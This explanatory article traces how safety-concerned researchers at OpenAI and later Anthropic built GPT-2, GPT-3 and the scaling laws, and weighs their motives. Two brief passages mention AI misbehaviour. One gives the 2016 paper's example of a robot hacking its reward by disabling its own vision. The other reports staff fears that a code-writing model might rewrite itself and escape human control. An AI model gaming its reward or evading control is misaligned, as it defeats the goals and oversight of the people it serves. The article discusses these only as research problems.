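# Safety-motivated researchers who ended up driving AI scaling and capabilities

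## Who are these researchers, and what did they set out to do?

Several of the researchers who made modern artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable entered the field out of concern for safety, or turned to its dangers early on. Most of them worked at OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, at some point between 2016 and 2022. There they built GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020), large language models that learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text and can then write, translate and answer questions. They also measured how steadily such models improve as they grow, and fitted formulas called scaling laws to the trend. Some developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Around the end of 2020, a group of them left to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

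People disagree about how to interpret these careers. Some think the researchers' jobs gradually changed until they were no longer doing the work they came to do. Others think the researchers deliberately chose this path because they expected powerful AI to arrive and thought it better to be among those building it. A more mundane possibility is that the public only hears about the few safety researchers who became famous for building AI.

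### Dario Amodei's route into AI

Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, began as a physicist. His father died of a rare illness in 2006, and within four years a new treatment had turned it from 50% fatal to 95% curable. According to a profile by the technology newsletter Big Technology (2025), the death moved Amodei from theoretical physics to biology. He studied the retina at Princeton and then tumour proteins at Stanford, where he concluded that the problems were "beyond human scale" and that AI might supply the thousands of researchers they needed. In November 2014 he joined the Chinese search company Baidu, whose AI team found that speech recognition improved smoothly as they added data, computing power and model size. He then spent ten months at Google, where he began to worry about the harm such fast-improving technology could do, and in 2016 he moved to OpenAI to work on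 safety. By 2020 he was leading the GPT-3 project and had 50 to 60% of the company's computing power at his disposal.

Amodei's own accounts also give reasons other than safety for entering the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he wrote that he joined AI in 2014 because he expected it to become the most effective way to speed up medical research, and that he came to understand the risks afterwards. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha 2023), a conversation with an investor, he instead traced his interest to the end of his undergraduate years, when he studied Moore's Law (the steady growth in the power of computer chips) and read the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He said he went into neuroscience because a brain was the nearest thing to an intelligence that he could study. The two accounts can both be true, since a person may have several reasons and give the one that suits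 the occasion.

Amodei saw the smooth curves at Baidu before he did any safety work. Jack Clark, a colleague at OpenAI who later co-founded Anthropic, told Big Technology that Amodei "looked at this technology and assumed it would work", and that anyone who assumes this can hardly avoid worrying about safety. If Clark is right, Amodei's worry about safety and his faith in scaling grew from the same belief, and he was not a cautious man converted by an ambitious laboratory.

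### The basic terms

Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research is work meant to lower the chance that AI systems cause serious harm. A large part of it is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. A project counts as both safety and capabilities research if it is meant to reduce harm but its main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. Much of the argument about these researchers comes from such projects.

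Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which a language model predicts what comes next in a text and adjusts its internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely next time. GPT-3 came mostly from pretraining with far more compute than was used for GPT-2.

Pretraining a bigger model is plainly capabilities research on the definition above. Dario Amodei resisted the label in an interview in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). He compared large models to a computing cluster or an office, which any organisation needs whatever its goals, and said that what matters is "what you do on top of these models". But unlike a new office, a larger model extends the abilities of AI systems, and competitors can learn from it even if its makers use it only for safety experiments.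 His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, was more direct in the same interview, saying that capabilities were the "central pillar" of the company's research and that safety work wrapped around it like a helix.

However, work on capabilities may also have done part of the work of alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks that models pick up an understanding of human values from pretraining on human writing, a technique that also makes them more capable. He may be too hopeful, as the article's title suggests, but the possibility makes it harder to weigh the good and harm in any one of these careers.

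Role drift is a gradual change in what a person's job accomplishes, away from the purpose for which they took it. For example, a researcher might join a laboratory to test a method for supervising AI, find that the method needs a better model, and help to train one. Two years later she runs the team that trains all the laboratory's models, though no one ever asked her to change sides. Amodei's path from 2016 to 2020 fits this pattern, but it also fits a deliberate plan, which is how he has described it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said that the founders, while still at OpenAI, had been making a bet on "scaling plus safety". However, he said this in 2022, when the bet was already succeeding, and the dates of his jobs are consistent with either explanation.

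### What counts as evidence of a safety motive

The best evidence of these researchers' motives is a document from before the capability work, such as a paper on AI risk, a post on a safety team or a memo. Later recollection is weaker because people tidy up their reasons, and some of these people have a great deal at stake. The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires*, published after the company's stock market flotation in November 2026, cited a Forbes estimate that each of the seven co-founders held shares worth more than $20 billion. Those stakes don't show that their accounts are false, but they are a reason to prefer papers from 2016 to interviews from 2026.

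Even an early paper shows only that someone took a problem seriously enough to work on it, not why they went into AI.

The best-known early document of this sort is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were then at Google Brain, Google's AI research group; John Schulman was at OpenAI, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They proposed five research problems and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

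Two of the problems arise when the designer writes down the wrong goal. A robot that earns reward only for cleaning fast may knock over a vase in its way, which is a negative side effect. A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess may disable its own vision, which is reward hacking. Another problem, scalable oversight, arises when the right goal is impractical to check often. For example, the robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep a stray phone, but it cannot ask the owner about every object. The remaining two problems come from the learning process. Safe exploration means letting the robot try ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Robustness to distributional shift means the robot copes when it moves from the office where it learned to a factory floor where the same habits are dangerous.

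For each problem, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested approaches and usually pointed out their flaws. To limit side effects, for example, one could penalise the robot by $d(s_i, s_0)$, the distance between the world's present state, $s_i$, and its initial state, $s_0$. The robot would then spare the vase, but it would also resist every other change, including changes that people make. One could instead compare the future under the robot's own behaviour with the future under a "null" policy, $\pi_{null}$, in which it does nothing. This avoids the first problem, but doing nothing is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops acting while carrying a heavy box is not being passive.

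"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is calm in tone. Amodei and colleagues expected AI to be "overwhelmingly beneficial", saw no need to invoke superintelligent machines to discuss accidents, and thought that progress on these problems would also make AI more useful. They chose problems that were ready for experiment and relevant to the most advanced systems of the day. The paper is good evidence that they cared about safety as an engineering matter, but rather weak evidence that they feared catastrophe in 2016. It also suggests a way of working that requires capable systems to study.

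*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still treats the original paper as a commonly cited classification, and tests three of its categories against real cases to find what they leave out. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) lists the paper in its references, along with two later works by people in the same circle: a proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei to have AI systems debate each other before a human judge, and a second list of open safety problems by Schulman, Steinhardt and two colleagues.

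### The main people

The ten people in the table all had a substantial part in work that made AI systems more capable, and a dated document shows each one's concern about AI's risks. Olah isn't in the table because his main work is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

Seven of the ten now work at Anthropic. Five of those seven are among the co-founders whose joint company holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Benjamin Mann left OpenAI with the same group but is not in that company. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic still thinks it fair to call him a co-founder, and that he signed a letter from AI insiders to the US government in July 2026. Clark, a former technology journalist, runs Anthropic's think tank,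 the Anthropic Institute, as Gillespie (2026) noted in *Anthropic Co-Founder*. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders* describes Tom Brown as an engineer who came from start-ups and Jared Kaplan as a physics professor. In October 2024 Kaplan also took charge of the safety assessments that precede each model release, according to NeuronFeed's unsigned profile, *Jared Kaplan*.

Christiano moved the other way, from a laboratory to oversight. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) lists his posts at a research non-profit, a US government centre and the board of OpenAI's foundation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not mean his joining to endorse or criticise the company's safety practices, and that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Patel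 (2026) interviewed Schulman in September for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, as one of several researchers at what Patel called "openish companies".

| Person | Dated evidence of concern | Capability work | Role now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Led GPT-3; scaling laws; RLHF | Chief executive, Anthropic |
| Jared Kaplan | Anthropic's first alignment paper, December 2021 | Scaling laws (2020) | Chief science officer, Anthropic |
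| Sam McCandlish | Same paper, December 2021 | Scaling laws (2020) | Chief architect, Anthropic, per The Week |
| Tom Brown | First paper on learning from human preferences with modern methods, 2017 | First author of the GPT-3 paper | Chief compute officer, Anthropic, per Mint |
| Benjamin Mann | Anthropic's first alignment paper, December 2021; insiders' letter, July 2026 | GPT-3 | Co-leads Anthropic Labs, the experimental arm, per Dina |
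| Jack Clark | Report on malicious uses of AI, 2018 | Policy work on GPT-2; co-author of the GPT-3 paper | Head of public benefit, Anthropic, per The Week |
| Paul Christiano | *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | RLHF | Executive director, Alignment Research Center; OpenAI Foundation board; adviser to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, per BetaKit |
| Geoffrey Irving | Debate proposal, 2018 | RLHF for language models; Gopher, a large model at DeepMind | Chief scientist, UK AI Security Institute (as of 2025) |
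| Jan Leike | Human-preferences paper, 2017 | RLHF for GPT-3's successors | Leads Alignment Science at Anthropic, per Transformer |
| John Schulman | *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Reinforcement-learning algorithms; helped lead the work on ChatGPT | Chief scientist, Thinking Machines Lab (as of 2025) |

The evidence in the second column is uneven. It predates GPT-3 for seven of the ten researchers, but for Kaplan, McCandlish and Mann it comes from afterwards, when they were already at a company that presented itself as a safety company. Amodei said in the Future of Life Institute interview that all seven founders "think and care a lot about AI safety", but he was speaking for the others a year after they had started the company together.

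### Mixed motives, and people who do not fit

Curiosity explains some of this work at least as well as worry does. Anjney Midha pointed out in his conversation with Amodei that four of Anthropic's first seven co-founders had trained in physics. A smooth curve that holds over many orders of magnitude is the kind of result physicists like to find. Rivalry also played a part. Elon Musk helped fund OpenAI partly because he feared that Google would gain control of AI, according to Big Technology, and Amodei at first hesitated to join and went to Google instead.

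Some of the central figures do not belong on a list of safety-motivated researchers. Alec Radford, first author of the papers on the original GPT and GPT-2, came to these models from research on programs that generate images and text. He speaks little in public and is not known to have given safety as his reason for working on them.

It is harder to tell whether Ilya Sutskever was motivated by safety early on. He helped start the boom in neural networks in 2012, co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist while it built the GPT models. In 2023 he became co-leader, with Leike, of a team for aligning superintelligent AI, and the following year he left to found a company called Safe Superintelligence. In an email of January 2016, which OpenAI later published, he argued that the laboratory should become less open as powerful AI came closer, which may be evidence of an early concern for safety.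 But he also recommended openness for the time being because it helped with recruitment, which supports a more sceptical reading.

The table has a larger problem that better evidence about individuals would not fix. It includes only people whose capability work succeeded, and leaves out anyone who took up AI safety in 2016 and is still doing only that. It therefore cannot show how often safety researchers end up advancing capabilities. To find that out, one would have to choose a group without regard to what its members did later, such as everyone who published on AI safety in 2016, and follow them all to the present.

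*Concrete Problems* had six authors, a very small group of that kind. Amodei and Schulman went on to lead major capability projects. Christiano stayed in alignment research, though his best-known method came to be used in commercial chatbots. Olah has continued to work on interpretability, at a company that also trains some of the most capable models in the world. Six people are too few to estimate how often safety researchers move into capabilities work, and the paper is famous partly because of what its authors did later.

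## Why did researchers worried about AI build GPT-2 and GPT-3?

Safety researchers at OpenAI first wanted a large language model to experiment on. In 2017 one of Dario Amodei's teams was teaching a simulated figure to do backflips by asking people which of its attempts looked better. The method worked, but learning a backflip shows little about whether a machine can learn what people value, so Amodei wanted to try the method on a system that could use language. By the time OpenAI built GPT-3, he was also giving other reasons, and most of the later criticism is about those.

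Much of the inside story comes from the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025). Deck (2025) called it "meticulous" in *The True Threat of OpenAI*, a review for The Nation. Hao criticizes both OpenAI's leaders and the safety researchers. In the chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025), she wrote that those who feared AI and those who wanted to speed it up were "preaching from the same bible". Her account of who argued what inside the company relies largely on interviews, some with people she doesn't name, though a few points can be checked against OpenAI's own papers.

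### From GPT-1 to GPT-2

In 2018 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained the first GPT, short for "generative pre-trained transformer". A transformer is a type of neural network, invented at Google, that lets each word in a text draw on the words before it. GPT-1 had about 100 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team pretrained it on a large body of text and then fine-tuned it, training it a little further on labelled examples of a particular task.

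GPT-1 got little attention outside the company, but it impressed Amodei. He told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that he had already thought next-word prediction was a rich task. To continue a story in which Mary puts an object in a room and Chuck removes it while she is away, a model has to work out what Mary believes. Radford's results persuaded him that a model that predicted text well was "halfway to everywhere", because a little further training adapted it to translation or logic problems.

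GPT-1 was still too weak for the safety work. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model good enough for a "meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". He said this before GPT-3 existed and before he had his own company to defend.

So the two projects merged. Radford collected a larger and more varied set of texts, while Amodei and other safety researchers trained a series of bigger models, ending with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and released it in stages because it feared misuse. Later that year the safety team fine-tuned GPT-2 on people's preferences between its outputs, so the stated purpose was sincere.

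Other safety ideas needed better models, including the 2018 debate proposal and amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with the help of AI systems that handle parts of it. Amodei told Patel that model quality limited every attempt at debate, because a judge learns nothing from two systems that can't argue coherently.

However, the models had to be much better than the researchers expected. In comments under his 2023 post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano wrote that he had expected debate and similar methods to begin working on models the size of Curie, a mid-sized GPT-3 model, and that he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. If so, even the full GPT-3 was too small for much of the research meant to justify building such models. Christiano concluded that safety researchers could have waited for others to build the larger models and meanwhile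 worked on methods that suited small ones.

### The Gates demonstration and the plan for GPT-3

GPT-2 also helped OpenAI raise money. In early 2019 Microsoft was considering an investment. According to Hao, its chief executive was in favour but its co-founder, Bill Gates, was not. OpenAI's game-playing system and robotic hand had not impressed Gates, who wanted a model that could digest books, grasp scientific ideas and help with research.

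In April 2019 a small group of researchers flew to Seattle to show Gates an enlarged version of GPT-2. It could summarise a little and more or less answer questions, and Hao reports that this swayed him just enough. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Safety researchers had helped to build the model for experiments with human feedback, and it ended up helping to fund GPT-3.

As part of the deal, Microsoft was also about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's V100 chips, then the most powerful available for training neural networks. Amodei proposed using all of them at once to train a single language model. At the time, researchers considered a training run on a few dozen chips large, and doctoral students at leading American universities felt lucky to have ten.

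Many colleagues doubted that the plan would work. Some argued for scaling up in smaller steps, which they thought would be more scientific and predictable. But OpenAI's leaders backed Amodei, for reasons that had little to do with safety. Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his belief that transformers would keep improving with size, the co-founder Greg Brockman wanted to raise OpenAI's profile, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted to try the most ambitious option. OpenAI soon promoted Amodei to vice-president of research.

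The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), supports part of this story. In their list of contributions, Brown, Mann and colleagues wrote that Amodei "designed and led the research". They credited Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would keep improving, and thanked Geoffrey Irving and Christiano for early discussions about scale. They described the hardware only as "part of" a Microsoft cluster of V100 chips, so OpenAI may never have carried out Amodei's proposal to use all 10,000 together.

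The same paper contains much less evidence of a safety motive. In the introduction, Brown and colleagues justified the project by saying that labelled data is costly to collect for every task, that fine-tuned models can learn misleading shortcuts, and that people need only a few examples to learn something new. None of these reasons concerns catastrophic risk. They came closest to the subject near the end, where they named learning goals from human feedback as a promising next step. Scientists don't put all their motives into a paper, but a reader in 2020 would have taken this one for capabilities research.

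### What GPT-3 could do

GPT-3 has almost the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many parameters, 175 billion in total. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 570 gigabytes of text, compared with 40 for GPT-2.

One can estimate the calculation involved. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. GPT-3 read 300 billion tokens, which gives

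$$6 \times (175 \times 10^9) \times (300 \times 10^9) \approx 3 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. A computer that performed a million billion operations every second would need about ten years. GPT-2 had taken something like a hundredth of that.

Brown and colleagues wanted to know whether a model of this size could pick up a task without fine-tuning. In the "few-shot" setting, they wrote several solved examples into the prompt, usually between 10 and 100, and then a new problem. The model's parameters stayed fixed. It calculated the most likely continuation $y$ of the whole text,

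$$P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_K, y_K, x),$$

where each $x_i$ is an example problem, $y_i$ is its solution and $x$ is the new problem. In the "zero-shot" setting they gave it an instruction and no examples.

On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples and 71.2% with them. The best earlier system, which was fine-tuned and could look things up in a store of documents, scored 68.0%. With examples, GPT-3 also correctly answered all two-digit additions, 80.2% of three-digit ones and about a tenth of five-digit ones. The next largest model in the study, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only half the time. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found 17, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers.

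It failed elsewhere. Asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than a coin toss.

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* described this ability to learn from examples in the prompt as "mostly absent" in GPT-2, but Amodei had seen a trace of it. He told Midha that GPT-2, given five English sentences with French translations, would try to translate a sixth. The result was terrible, almost worse than replacing each word from a dictionary, but he saw it as the start of something with no obvious limit.

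The few-shot results meant that a company could use one very expensive model for many jobs without a new dataset for each. Whatever its builders' motives, this made GPT-3 far easier to sell than GPT-2.

### The claim that scaling was inevitable

One justification inside OpenAI was that another company would soon build such models anyway, perhaps with less care. The GPT-3 paper lends this some support with its list of the largest language models of the preceding two years. By early 2020, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had all built models larger than GPT-2, with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters respectively.

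But going from 17 billion to 175 billion parameters was a much larger step than any of those companies had just taken. Although they were also scaling up, OpenAI probably reached that size earlier than anyone else would have. Hao thinks the others would have taken much longer, because no other company was ready to spend so much on scaling.

If scaling was inevitable, OpenAI would have gained little by abstaining. But Amodei still needed an argument that OpenAI should scale as fast as it could, which his more cautious colleagues disputed.

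### Getting ahead in order to hold back

OpenAI had warned that people might misuse GPT-2, and a larger model would make the danger worse. According to Hao, Amodei argued that this was a reason for OpenAI to scale its language model as quickly as possible but not release it immediately, and Altman agreed.

The reasoning depends on lead time, meaning how long the nearest rival would need to build an equally capable model. With a year's lead, OpenAI could spend most of the year studying its model and making it safer, and still be first to release it. If the lead were only a month, a careful laboratory that paused for longer would be overtaken by a less careful one. A bigger model should mean a longer lead, so Amodei wanted GPT-3 to be as big as possible. *Gods and Demons* summarises his position as speeding up the development of AI while holding back its adoption.

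This only works if the leader doesn't help its rivals catch up, but OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. (*The AI Index* gives July for the model's unveiling, and some critics date the paper to December, when it appeared at a conference.) The paper listed the number of layers, learning rate and batch size for eight models, and the mixture of texts used to train them. It also showed that performance rose smoothly with size, which may have been the most useful thing for a competitor to learn. Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown and Jack Clark all helped write it, so the safety-minded researchers had themselves given away a good part of the lead, whatever Altman did afterwards.

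In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which let other companies use the model in their own products. SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to Hao's book, says the safety staff objected because GPT-3 was good at writing code. They feared that a program with this skill might one day rewrite itself and escape human control. OpenAI's leaders launched the API anyway, and largely overruled the safety staff when they kept asking for tighter controls.

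Amodei has described the same skill with more enthusiasm. In his conversation with Midha, he recalled being surprised that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs, although Python made up at most 1% of its training text and nobody had carefully selected it. He concluded that more code and more compute would make the models much better at reasoning. He was speaking three years later, as the head of a company that sold such models, so his account may leave out some of what he felt in 2020.

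Given the evidence OpenAI had, it was reasonable to sell supervised access to GPT-3 through an API. Customers never received the model's parameters, so the company could monitor what they did and cut them off. Brown and colleagues had also looked for signs of misuse by following online forums where people discussed disinformation and fraud. They found that people there had talked about using language models after GPT-2's release, but they found no successful attempts. They judged that the threat from such people was "not immediate".

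It didn't support the lead-time argument, though, because rivals could learn that large models had paying customers without having GPT-3's parameters. Hao reports that researchers at several other laboratories soon asked for more computing power. According to SuperSummary, the API's success encouraged OpenAI's leaders to turn more of their work into products. The lead was supposed to give OpenAI time for safety work, but the company used it largely to build a business, and around the end of 2020 Amodei and his allies left.

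Hao places much of the blame on Altman. In her account, he had already decided on the launch and the terms of the Microsoft deal while letting dissenters believe they still had a say, and Amodei felt misled. *Gods and Demons* adds that many in the safety camp came to think Altman had co-opted and twisted their work. If that is right, Amodei did not plan the outcome, but his argument had always relied on the restraint of executives he did not control, at a company that had just accepted a billion dollars from Microsoft.

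Christiano, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI, has conceded part of the critics' case. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that the main argument for a harmful effect was that safety-motivated people had helped train language models at all. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, guessed in the same exchange that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had brought more investment into AI than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. Neither man had a way to measure this. They disagreed about much else, but both thought that training the models had mattered a lot.

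### The hardware overhang

Another argument for scaling early was about the overhang, the ratio $C_{max}/C$. Here $C_{max}$ is the largest training run that the world's chips and budgets would allow, and $C$ is the largest that anyone has carried out.

Chipmakers improve their products every year, partly for video games and other uses, so $C_{max}$ rises even if AI laboratories do nothing. If the laboratories wait ten years and somebody then discovers that larger models work much better, that person can increase $C$ by the whole ratio almost at once. The world gets a very capable system without the weaker ones in between, which would have shown researchers how such systems fail and given everyone else time to adjust. If laboratories scale up early instead, the ratio stays small. Later progress has to wait for better chips, so it should be more gradual.

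Christiano has written that this was a common motivation in OpenAI's early days. In hindsight, he believed the effect was real and guessed that it outweighed all the extra safety work people would have done if AI had advanced more slowly. *Gods and Demons* reports that a 2021 OpenAI research plan used the term "hardware overhang", and Altman made a similar argument in his 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. The plan and the essay both came after GPT-3, and Christiano was writing from memory, so it is hard to tell how much the argument influenced anyone in 2019.

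Critics object that the supply of chips is not fixed. When OpenAI trained larger models, Microsoft built more data centres for it, and Nvidia made more chips as orders grew. Scaling early therefore raises $C_{max}$ as well as $C$. The overhang may barely shrink, while powerful AI arrives sooner.

A defender can reply that new factories take years to build, and that AI was a small part of the market when OpenAI trained GPT-3. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* suspected that demand for these chips had come mainly from cryptocurrency until shortly before 2023. If so, 10,000 V100s can't have changed Nvidia's plans much. This seems right about GPT-3's own training run, but GPT-3 also created demand by showing what the chips could do. Altman later weakened the overhang argument by seeking investors for new chip factories, since someone worried about an overhang should not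 want to enlarge it.

The overhang argument also fits badly with what OpenAI did. It supports steady growth in small steps, as Amodei's cautious colleagues had asked, whereas the lead-time argument supports one big jump. GPT-3 used about a hundred times as much compute as GPT-2 and came out fifteen months later.

Perhaps 2020 was still a good time for a jump in scale, because the models were too weak to do much harm. Brown and colleagues noted that GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge. Using up the spare computing power then was surely safer than doing so once models could act on their own. But the plan could work only if later growth slowed to the pace at which chips improved, and in 2021, according to SuperSummary, OpenAI's leaders decided to train on ever more chips.

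## What did the scaling-laws research find, and what was it for?

Before a company spends millions of dollars on a single training run, it wants to know how good the model will be. In January 2020, four months before OpenAI published GPT-3, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) gave formulas for estimating this. Other researchers had already found similar patterns, but this paper became the usual reference for language models, and GPT-3 was the first large-scale use of its results.

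### What the team measured

Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers on text from about 20 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The smallest model had 768 parameters and the largest had 1.5 billion, about the size of GPT-2. They also varied the amount of training text, from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and the shape of the models, from deep and narrow to shallow and wide.

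The researchers judged each model by its loss on text it had not seen. If a model gives probability $p$ to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$, which is near zero when $p$ is close to 1 and rises steeply as $p$ approaches 0. The model's overall loss is the average over many tokens, and it can never reach zero because human writing is partly unpredictable.

The loss followed a power law in each of three quantities: the number of parameters $N$, the number of training tokens $D$, and the compute $C$.

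$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \quad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}, \quad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

The formula for parameters holds when there is plenty of text and training time, and the formula for data holds when the model is large enough. The formula for compute holds when the developer picks the best model size for the available compute. $N$ excludes parameters that only encode the vocabulary and the positions of words. $C$ is measured in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a million billion operations per second for a day. The large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens, so the exponents are more meaningful.

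Suppose a developer makes a model ten times larger. Its loss is multiplied by $10^{-0.076} \approx 0.84$, a fall of about 16%. For the step from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, the factor is

$$\left(\frac{175}{1.5}\right)^{-0.076} \approx 0.70,$$

a fall of about 30%. The formula puts the loss at 2.30 for the smaller model and 1.60 for the larger. In terms of probability, the typical chance that the model gives to the correct next token doubles, from about 10% to about 20%. These figures only illustrate the formula, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 on different text and stopped well before it had learned all it could.

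With exponents this small, halving the loss by adding parameters alone takes about 9,000 times as many, and halving it through compute takes about a million times as much. But the improvement was steady over more than six orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends bending at the upper end.

The shape of the model hardly mattered. The ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. This was perhaps the most encouraging result for a well-funded laboratory, because it meant the laboratory could improve a language model without a clever idea about its design.

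### What a fall in loss says about abilities

A model's loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of it unrelated to any ability people care about. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the average could hide sudden changes in what a model can do. They compared this improvement to economic growth, which can be steady for decades without showing which technologies are behind it.

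GPT-3's sudden ability to add two-digit numbers soon provided an example, since the formula for loss gave no reason to expect it. Dario Amodei made the same point to Patel in 2023, saying that one can sometimes predict the loss to several significant figures, but that predicting when arithmetic or coding ability will emerge is as hard as predicting the weather on a particular day.

Amodei added that some of these jumps are less sudden than they appear. The probability a model assigns to the correct answer to an arithmetic problem may rise from one in a million to one in a thousand long before the model first gets the problem right. Tracking that probability would give forecasters some warning, but they would have to know beforehand which ability to track.

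There is also no accepted explanation of why the loss follows a power law. Kaplan and colleagues called the relations with model size and compute "especially mysterious" and said that without a theory it was hard to tell when to trust them. Amodei offered Patel the rough intuition that language has a few very common patterns, such as nouns and verbs following each other, and a long tail of rarer and subtler ones, so each tenfold increase in scale might capture more of the tail. He said that this did not explain why the curve should be so smooth. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the cause as an open question, and splits the loss into components to find out which ones shrink as models grow.

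### Turning a budget into a model size

Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute $C$ has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as $C^{0.73}$ and the amount of text only as $C^{0.27}$. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model $10^{0.73} \approx 5.4$ times larger and train it on $10^{0.27} \approx 1.9$ times as much text.

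Kaplan and colleagues also advised training larger models and stopping early, writing that "big models may be more important than big data." At the time, researchers usually trained a model until it had almost stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a model 2.7 times larger could reach the same loss with 65% less compute if training stopped while its loss was still about 10% above its eventual level.

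This advice turned out to be wrong in an important way. In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which reported on more than 400 models they had trained. In one set of experiments, they fixed the compute and varied the size of the model. Very small models did badly because they had too few parameters, very large ones because they were trained on too little text, and the best size lay in between.

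They also fitted a formula to all their results:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss from the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. Minimising the total loss with $6ND$ held equal to the compute budget $C$ gives a best model size that grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about equal, the exponent is about a half, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46.

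The gap between the two rules widens as the budget grows. The table uses 0.50 for the DeepMind rule.

| Increase in compute | Kaplan: parameters | Kaplan: tokens | Hoffmann: parameters | Hoffmann: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

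Much of the error came from the learning rate, which sets how much a model's parameters change at each training step. Developers lower it gradually during a run, and the model makes some of its gains near the end, when the changes are small. Kaplan and colleagues planned their runs for a fixed length, then used losses from partway through to stand in for shorter runs. But a run planned to be short lowers its learning rate sooner and ends with a lower loss. Their method made large, briefly trained models look worse than they were at small budgets, so the best model size appeared to start low and climb steeply as budgets grew. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

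Kaplan and colleagues had come close to spotting the problem. They wrote in their caveats that short runs might work better with a higher learning rate, but that they had not tried this.

Their formulas also conflicted with each other. At around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, about three times the compute used to train GPT-3, the formula for compute predicted a lower loss than the formula for data allowed. Kaplan and colleagues noticed this and concluded that their laws must break down by that point, perhaps because a model would already have learned everything that text can reliably teach. The DeepMind rule suggests a simpler explanation, that they had recommended too little data. If data grows as $C^{0.5}$, their formula for data makes the loss fall as $C^{-0.0475}$, very close to the $C^{-0.050}$ in their formula for compute, and the conflict nearly disappears.

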